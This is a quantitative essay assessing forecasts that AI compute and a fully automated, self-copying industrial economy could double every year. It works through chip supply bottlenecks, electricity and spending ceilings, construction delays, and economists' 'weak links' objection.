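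The cost of computing is especially uncertain because plausible estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain span a factor of 10,000. Binder uses a central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which implies that an eight-chip server could replace about 130 workers. The server costs $425,000, including its share of a data centre. Binder says it would pay for itself in about a week, but with an annual salary of $70,000 per worker, these figures give about two and a half weeks.

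All these rates assume that machines can do every job the growing industries need. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a 2023 review, gave about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. AI has advanced a lot since then, but physical work still involves many fiddly tasks. A reader commenting on *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a proposal for an automated machine shop, pointed out that machinists still replace worn cutting edges and clear tangles of metal shavings by hand.

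Claim B assumes full automation, so these doubts don't refute it, but they do limit what we can infer from it about the near future. The assumption covers only the work an industry needs to copy itself, so it doesn't require automating doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

### Growth after cheap oil

The depletion step in Binder's table is too mild for an economy that keeps doubling. It accounts for poorer ores and the switch away from fossil fuels by doubling the equipment needed for mining, oil and gas. This is reasonable for metals. Copper ore is now about 0.5% copper, down from 2% in 1900, and an economy ten times the size of today's would need about 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. But copper mining is such a small part of industry that this would hardly slow growth, and many electrical products could use aluminium instead.

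Oil is a bigger problem. About 1,500 billion barrels remain recoverable. Binder estimates that duplicating the world's equipment and buildings would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that a fivefold expansion would need more oil than exists. An economy that doubled every year would therefore have to replace oil within two or three years.

Binder's growth rates for a fully electric economy are well below the 0.70 in the table. With factories running day and night, growth is 0.45 a year using solar power and four hours of batteries at projected 2030 costs, or 0.50 using nuclear power. At those rates, the economy doubles every 17 to 18 months, before accounting for construction delays. Binder acknowledges elsewhere that an economy without fossil fuels would have doubling times "closer to two years than one". With today's production methods, the claim of yearly doubling therefore holds at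 best for the first doubling or two.

### Who would buy the output

A common objection to forecasts of very fast growth is that nobody could use so many goods. AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* argues that growth of 30% a year would require massive increases in consumption.

Von Neumann's economy avoids this problem because it has no consumers. Factories buy all the machines and use them to make more machines. Binder measures physical output rather than GDP because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse as output grew. The objection applies more to GDP forecasts than to claim B.

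Someone would still have to want the machines, however. People invest because they expect goods, profits or power later, and most will also want to consume something in the meantime. Economists often describe this choice with the Ramsey rule:

g = (r − ρ) / η

Here r is the growth rate with full reinvestment, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures their reluctance to consume less now in return for more later. The last growth rates in Binder's table correspond to ρ = 0.1 and η = 1.5, so people reinvest slightly more than half of what they could. This raises the doubling time from 14 months to 2.2 years when factories run day and night.

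Demand could also last for several doublings of output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. Competition could keep reinvestment high after that. If two countries started with equal production and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce twice as much as the second within about two years. But high investment isn't guaranteed. The United States now consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of its investment only replaces worn-out equipment.

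### Changing how things are made

Today's production methods suit an economy with expensive human workers and low interest rates, and a robot economy would have neither. Binder therefore recalculated the growth rate using methods that such an economy might choose, limited to current or past technology. The central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

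The safest change is to leave out the equipment and services that only human workers need. If construction is as fast as on today's best projects, this gives a growth rate of 0.88 per year, or a doubling time of about nine months. The doubling time falls to six or seven months if every plant also runs as well as the best ones, equipment is cheaper and less durable, and robot labour replaces some machinery.

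Older methods can shorten the doubling time further. Since 1947, American industry has replaced workers with machinery, so it produces more per worker but needs more equipment for each unit of output, which has more than halved its von Neumann growth rate. If robots made labour cheap, a 1947 steel mill with many workers and little machinery could again be the better choice. Binder found 97 products similar enough to compare across the decades and used the model to select the cheapest method for each. Combined with most of the other changes, this gives doubling times of four to five months.

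The fastest of these results are the least certain. The estimates of how much equipment could be simplified came from the AI model Claude, without data on actual designs. Binder also didn't recalculate the effects of running out of oil. If switching to electricity slowed this economy by the same proportion as in the earlier calculation, from 0.79 to 0.45, doubling would take about 7 to 15 months instead of 4 to 8. Consuming half the output would roughly double those times.

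### What living things can show

Living things copy themselves much faster than any of these industries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its mass in less than 48 hours, and the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* in less than ten minutes. According to Forethought, fruit fly populations can double in days in good conditions, and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar prefer to compare robots with animals that have brains, because robots would need to do complicated tasks. They conclude that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks.

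These examples prove that matter can organise itself into complex copies quickly, but not that an industry could do the same, because animals eat food that other organisms have already made. A rat colony supplied with grain is more like von Neumann's machine in its sea of spare parts than an industry that starts from raw materials. Duckweed is a better comparison because it builds itself from sunlight, air, water and minerals, though it doesn't have to make steel or computer chips.

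A robot's payback time doesn't determine the growth rate of industry, just as the time needed to make one molecular machine doesn't determine how fast a bacterium doubles. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017) models a bacterium as a set of these machines, which make themselves and everything else in the cell. The cell's doubling time also depends on how many machines work at once and on the minimum time that some large structures take to assemble.

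*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that machines could grow faster than organisms because engineers can plan ahead. Engineers can accept a short-term loss to build something that will speed up growth later, as a company does when it builds a factory, while evolution can't. But evolution has been improving organisms for billions of years, and nobody has yet built even a slow machine system that makes all its own parts.

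Size explains part of the difference in speed. Small things have more surface for their mass, so they can take in material faster, and their parts have less distance to move. The proposed automated machine shop therefore shrinks a 6,250-kilogram shop to a fifth of its size in each dimension, which reduces its mass to 50 kilograms. Its inventor estimates that it could double in about five weeks, compared with about a year for a full-sized shop with human workers. Some processes, such as heating, don't speed up in the same way.

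*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* finds that copying time tends to rise with the fourth root of mass, and places several proposed machines close to this trend. These proposals are weak evidence for it. A 443-ton space probe would take 54 years to copy itself, while NASA's 100-ton factory would take one year. Under the fourth-root rule, the probe should take only about 1.5 times as long as the factory. The factory's position on the trend is little evidence for it, because the NASA team assumed the copying time.

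## Checking construction times, chip supply, power and money

Claim A depends on today's companies delivering enough buildings, chips and electricity each year, and on someone paying for them, rather than on self-copying machines.

### Data centres and chip factories

A gigawatt-scale data centre typically takes 2.1 years to build, but the time varies widely. Among the sites that Epoch AI has tracked, the time from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power ranged from 1 year, which is xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, to 3.6 years. These dates are approximate because Epoch AI estimates the start from permits or satellite images of land clearing, and by default assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished.

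A two-year build doesn't prevent yearly doubling if companies start enough projects in advance. Under claim A, the power capacity of AI data centres has to grow about 1.5× a year, or 2.3-fold in 2.1 years. Builders would therefore always need projects under way with a combined capacity about 1.3 times that of all AI data centres now running, which today would be around 40 gigawatts.

Chip factories take longer to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first Arizona factory in April 2021 and started volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years later. Its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes less advanced chips, took two years and eight months. If the world's AI compute doubled every year, it would grow 11-fold in three and a half years, so chipmakers have to commit to factories long before most of the demand for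 them exists. If they overestimate demand, they are left with expensive idle plants.

### Which part of the chip is scarcest

An AI chip has a logic die, which does the calculating, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon. A shortage of logic dies, HBM or packaging capacity holds up the finished chip.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces how the shortage moved from one part to the next. In late 2024 and early 2025, packaging was in shortest supply, and Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's capacity. The shortage eased after TSMC expanded. Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites estimates from the research firm TrendForce that packaging capacity will reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and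 that the shortfall will narrow from about 20% to 10% over the year. If supply goes from 80% of demand to 90%, it has grown about 12% more than demand.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarce as the packaging shortage eased. By the second half of 2025 the four designers were buying almost all the HBM that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could make. The designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Since HBM made up roughly half of the 2024 total, spending on it nearly tripled, although some of that may reflect higher prices. Newer chips also need more HBM. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the earlier H200. In May 2026 all three suppliers were effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to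 pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

Advanced logic chips and the newest memory both depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company said the planned increases would not meet demand in either year and that it was looking into a further expansion. Customers were already trying to secure machines for 2030, according to *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026).

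Memory is therefore probably the tightest constraint in late 2026, followed closely by logic and lithography. SemiAnalysis likewise argues that large cloud companies would spend more if there were enough factories for advanced logic and memory.

Growth of 30% a year means doubling every 32 months, which looks far too slow for claim A, but AI can also use logic capacity that now goes to phones and computers. Epoch AI found that the four designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic in 2025, though they used over 90% of its HBM and advanced packaging.

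By a rough calculation, AI would take almost 20 years to use up that reserve and reach 100% of advanced logic output if the computing power of new AI chips doubled annually. If sales of computing power kept growing 2.5× a year, as they do now, it would take just over six. Both figures assume that advanced logic output grows 30% a year, in line with ASML's plans, and that the average AI chip keeps improving 1.38× a year. At that rate of improvement, companies would have to make 1.45× as many AI chips each year to double their computing power annually.

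The 20-year figure is optimistic, because chips have improved partly by using more silicon. If performance per unit of silicon improved only 1.2× a year, the growth in claim A would use up all advanced logic in eight and a half years. ASML's 30% also refers to new machines per year, but chip output depends on all the machines in use, and memory makers need some of the new ones. Logic supply therefore allows several years of yearly doubling, but perhaps not ten.

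AI already buys nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), leaving little to redirect from other buyers, so memory makers have to build new capacity for almost every extra chip.

### How many doublings are left

The limits on electricity and money are more definite. AI can't use more electricity than the world generates, and spending on AI can't exceed world economic output. It's easy to count the doublings left before each limit.

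Running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full power would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 gigawatts at about 5% of average US generation, which implies a US total of around 600 gigawatts. World generation averages about 3,500 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

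Two growth paths are worth comparing:

- **Today's pace.** The stock of compute grows 2.6× a year and computing per watt 1.34×, so power demand grows 1.94×. This agrees with Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, who finds that data centres' power requirements have roughly doubled every year. Spending grows 1.7×.
- **Claim A's minimum.** Compute doubles each year, so power demand grows 1.49×. Spending grows 1.34×, provided that performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year.

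| Ceiling | Starting point | Doublings left | Reached at today's pace | Reached at claim A's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US electricity, if all AI were in the US | 30 of 600 GW, end of 2025 | 4.3 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2033 |
| World electricity | 30 of 3,500 GW, end of 2025 | 6.9 | Early 2033 | Late 2037 |
| World economic output | About 1%, in 2026 | 6.6 | About 2035 | About 2042 |

If a starting figure is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time. For electricity, that is about a year at today's pace and 21 months at claim A's minimum. For spending, it is 16 months at today's pace and 28 months at the minimum.

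Errors of this size are likely. Epoch AI reports that data centres' average power draw is typically only 60–80% of their capacity, so the true starting figure for power is probably nearer 20 gigawatts than 30. The United States also hosts only part of the world's AI. If it hosted half, the US dates would be one doubling later, in 2031 and early 2035. But government statistics put average US generation nearer 500 gigawatts than 600, which would make the US dates three to six months earlier.

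The ceilings also rise, but slowly. If world electricity generation grew 3% a year, AI under claim A would reach it about a year later. Efficiency matters far more. If computing per watt stopped improving, AI under claim A would use as much electricity as the world generates today by late 2032, five years earlier than in the table.

Today's pace can't last ten years, because by 2033 AI would need more electricity than the world generates today. Claim A's minimum pace could last ten years without AI needing more than the world's current electricity generation or economic output. By the end of those ten years, AI would need almost half of that electricity and spending equal to about a fifth of that output. The spending figure depends on chip performance per dollar improving as fast as it does now. If it rose only 20% a year, spending would reach the whole of world output in about nine years.

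The costs of recent projects give a similar total. One large order of Google's TPU chips came with about $34.5 billion of debt for slightly over a gigawatt, and data centres to hold such chips took about $10.6 billion of debt per gigawatt. Together these come to roughly $45 billion per gigawatt. In the tenth year of claim A, companies would have to add about 540 gigawatts, which would cost $24 trillion at those prices. If the chips' cost per watt fell 10% a year, as recent trends in price and efficiency imply, the total would be about $12 trillion. The 19-fold rise in spending calculated earlier gives $19 trillion, in the middle of this range.

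### When power and money start to slow growth

Growth would become difficult well before AI used all the world's electricity. AI's electricity use would reach 10% of current world generation in 2029 at today's pace, or in early 2032 at claim A's minimum pace. From then on, even at the slower pace, world generation would have to rise by about 5% a year for AI alone.

Over the next few years, electricity seems less of an obstacle than chips. Ostrovsky argues that energy is cheap compared with AI hardware, so a company that can pay for chips can usually pay for power too. xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days by installing its own gas turbines. The existing grid also has spare capacity outside peak hours. If data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual electricity use by 0.25%, the US grid could free up 76 gigawatts. Operators have been slow to do this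 because stopping expensive chips is technically awkward.

Ostrovsky projects that US AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. If compute doubles yearly, which is Claim A's minimum, AI would need about 220 gigawatts worldwide at the end of 2030. If today's faster growth continues, it would need over 800. The projection therefore fits yearly doubling much better.

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle are already spending close to what they can fund themselves. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. Further growth in spending would then depend increasingly on borrowing.

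Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines whether lenders are willing to fund AI compute. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure programme when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, and investors have since lent nearly $50 billion for it. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, backs $30 billion of the debt in case Anthropic stops paying. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are last in line for repayment.

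Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the next year or two, especially as Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts in this way by 2028. But the guarantees come from companies that profit from selling the equipment. If demand for AI fell, these companies would be losing sales when lenders asked them to pay. Raising $50 billion this way once is therefore weak evidence that trillions could be raised.

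### From today's economy to a self-copying one

Claim B assumes an economy that already makes the right mix of goods for fast growth. The real economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machines and metals, so Binder also modelled how long switching to the right mix would take.

A simple version treats the automated industry as a newcomer that reinvests everything it makes and also receives money from outside. If K is its equipment, g its own growth rate and i the outside investment per year, then

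dK/dt = gK + i

Starting from nothing, it reaches a target size K* after ln(1 + gK*/i) / g years. Because the investment i is inside the logarithm, even a large change in it has a modest effect on the time. If investors put in 13% of US output each year, roughly what the country now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. At 0.1%, doubling takes about twelve years.

The full model divides the economy into 71 sectors. An imaginary planner decides how much each sector produces and where to build new capacity, without letting anyone's consumption fall below today's level. The planner can leave factories idle, but no sector can produce more than its equipment allows. Machinery and metals double within months, because the United States now makes little of either compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the important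 sectors, so Binder uses their output to track the growth of the whole economy.

| Assumptions | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Today's operating hours, no delays | 4.3 years | 1.9 years |
| Day and night, no delays | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Day and night, half-year delay, half of output reinvested | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| Day and night, one-year delay, half of output reinvested | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |

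Binder's summary that energy output doubles in about four years, and again in roughly half that time, comes from the third row. The two doublings take 6.6 years and increase the economy's energy output fourfold. An economy that doubled every year from the start would grow almost 100-fold in the same time.

Delays matter more than the savings rate. Reinvesting more than about 70% of output hardly helps, because the sectors that make machines can't expand any faster. Scrapping old buildings and equipment for their materials saves a few months at most, since people still use most of them and houses contain little that factories need.

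The half-year delay assumes that robots build much faster than today's crews. A data centre now takes 2.1 years to build, which corresponds to an average delay of about one year, so the last row is the better guide to the first doubling. The model also assumes that fully automated industry works well from the first day. Another assumption errs in the other direction, because companies will probably have built many more robots and chip factories than exist today by the time AI can do all the work.

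### Whether chips would hold back an automated economy

Given the shortages of memory and lithography machines, chips might also limit claim B. A reader of Binder's first post thought that doubling the output of cutting-edge chips every year might be the hardest part of doubling all physical capital. The industry is extremely complex and has long lead times, so extra spending might not speed it up enough. The reader acknowledged that the limit might appear only after several doublings.

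Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, even if they cost far more than expected, and that a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times. The second point is correct under steady growth. If a chip factory takes three and a half years to build, the materials used to build it are tied up for about 21 months on average before it starts producing. An economy that doubles every year would then need about 3.4 times as much invested in chip factories as it would without the delay, which is affordable if the sector is small.

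The same reasoning doesn't work during the transition, when the larger chip industry doesn't exist yet. New factories would produce nothing until they were built, however much investors spent. Binder was sceptical that chips would delay the transition but had not checked in detail, and acknowledged that a model with broad sectors could hide such a delay.

How many chips the economy needs depends mostly on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. At Binder's central estimate, an H100 running all the time could replace between eight and nine workers, and the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could replace about 170 million, roughly the whole US labour force. If replacing a worker took 100 times as much computing, which is within the range of published estimates, the same chips could replace only 1.7 million. Today's chip industry could easily supply the transition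 at Binder's estimate, but chips would be one of the main limits at the higher one.

Another reader pointed out that EUV machines limit production of only the most advanced chips. Factories could probably expand the output of older designs much faster, but those chips would need more electricity and silicon for the same computing. Measuring how much computing robots need for real factory work, and how well they run on older chips, would do more to settle this dispute than further modelling.

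### Whether the slowest tasks govern growth

Many economists doubt claim B for a more general reason. Making almost anything takes many different tasks, and the hardest ones to automate could hold back all the others. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, two economists at Stanford, developed a formal version of this "weak links" argument in 2026. In their model, automation speeds up growth, but only gradually, over decades. The argument has four premises:

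1. Production needs many tasks, and more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another.
2. Machines will take over these tasks gradually, and people will keep some of them for a long time.
3. People improve at their remaining tasks much more slowly than machines do.
4. As automated tasks become cheap, they make up a shrinking share of costs, so further improvements in them matter less and less.

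If all four hold, people's slow progress on the remaining tasks ends up setting the pace for the whole economy.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that every product needs 20 tasks in fixed proportions and that machines can do 19 of them at almost no cost. If the people doing the last task stay as they are, output doesn't rise. Binder replies that the workers freed from the other 19 tasks could join them, which gives the 20-fold growth mentioned earlier.

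The reply's arithmetic is valid, but it describes a single jump in output, after which growth slows again unless someone automates the last task. The reply also assumes that any worker can do the remaining work. If only a tenth of the freed workers could, the share of the workforce on the last task would rise from 5% to 14.5%, and output could grow only 2.9-fold, or about one and a half doublings. The remaining tasks might well require rare skills, such as installing lithography machines. Extra workers also wouldn't shorten some delays, such as waiting for a permit.

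Premise 1 is strongest for physical production, where no amount of steel can replace a missing chip. Premise 2 is weaker for claim B than for the economy as a whole, because claim B depends only on the tasks needed to make more machines, factories and power plants. A forecast of slow growth in total output therefore doesn't by itself refute claim B. But claim B still depends on thousands of tasks, and one that needed people could be enough to slow growth.

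The recent history of AI chips gives each side some support. The scarcest component limited growth, as the weak-links argument implies, and spending shifted towards it, with HBM's share of component costs rising from about half to two-thirds in two years. But the scarcest component kept changing. TSMC relieved the packaging shortage within about a year, and sales of computing power grew about 2.5× a year throughout. That growth relied on outside workers, suppliers and factory space, which a self-copying industry wouldn't have.

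The weak-links view would gain support if automated factories kept needing a few human specialists for years, and if those specialists' wages took a growing share of costs while output barely rose. It would also gain support if HBM or lithography machines stayed scarce despite very high prices and plenty of willing lenders. Binder's view would gain support if robots began to maintain and repair the machines they work with, or if newly trained workers filled the remaining jobs within months. The clearest evidence for it would be a steady fall in the time needed to build data centres, power plants and chip factories as robots took over the work.
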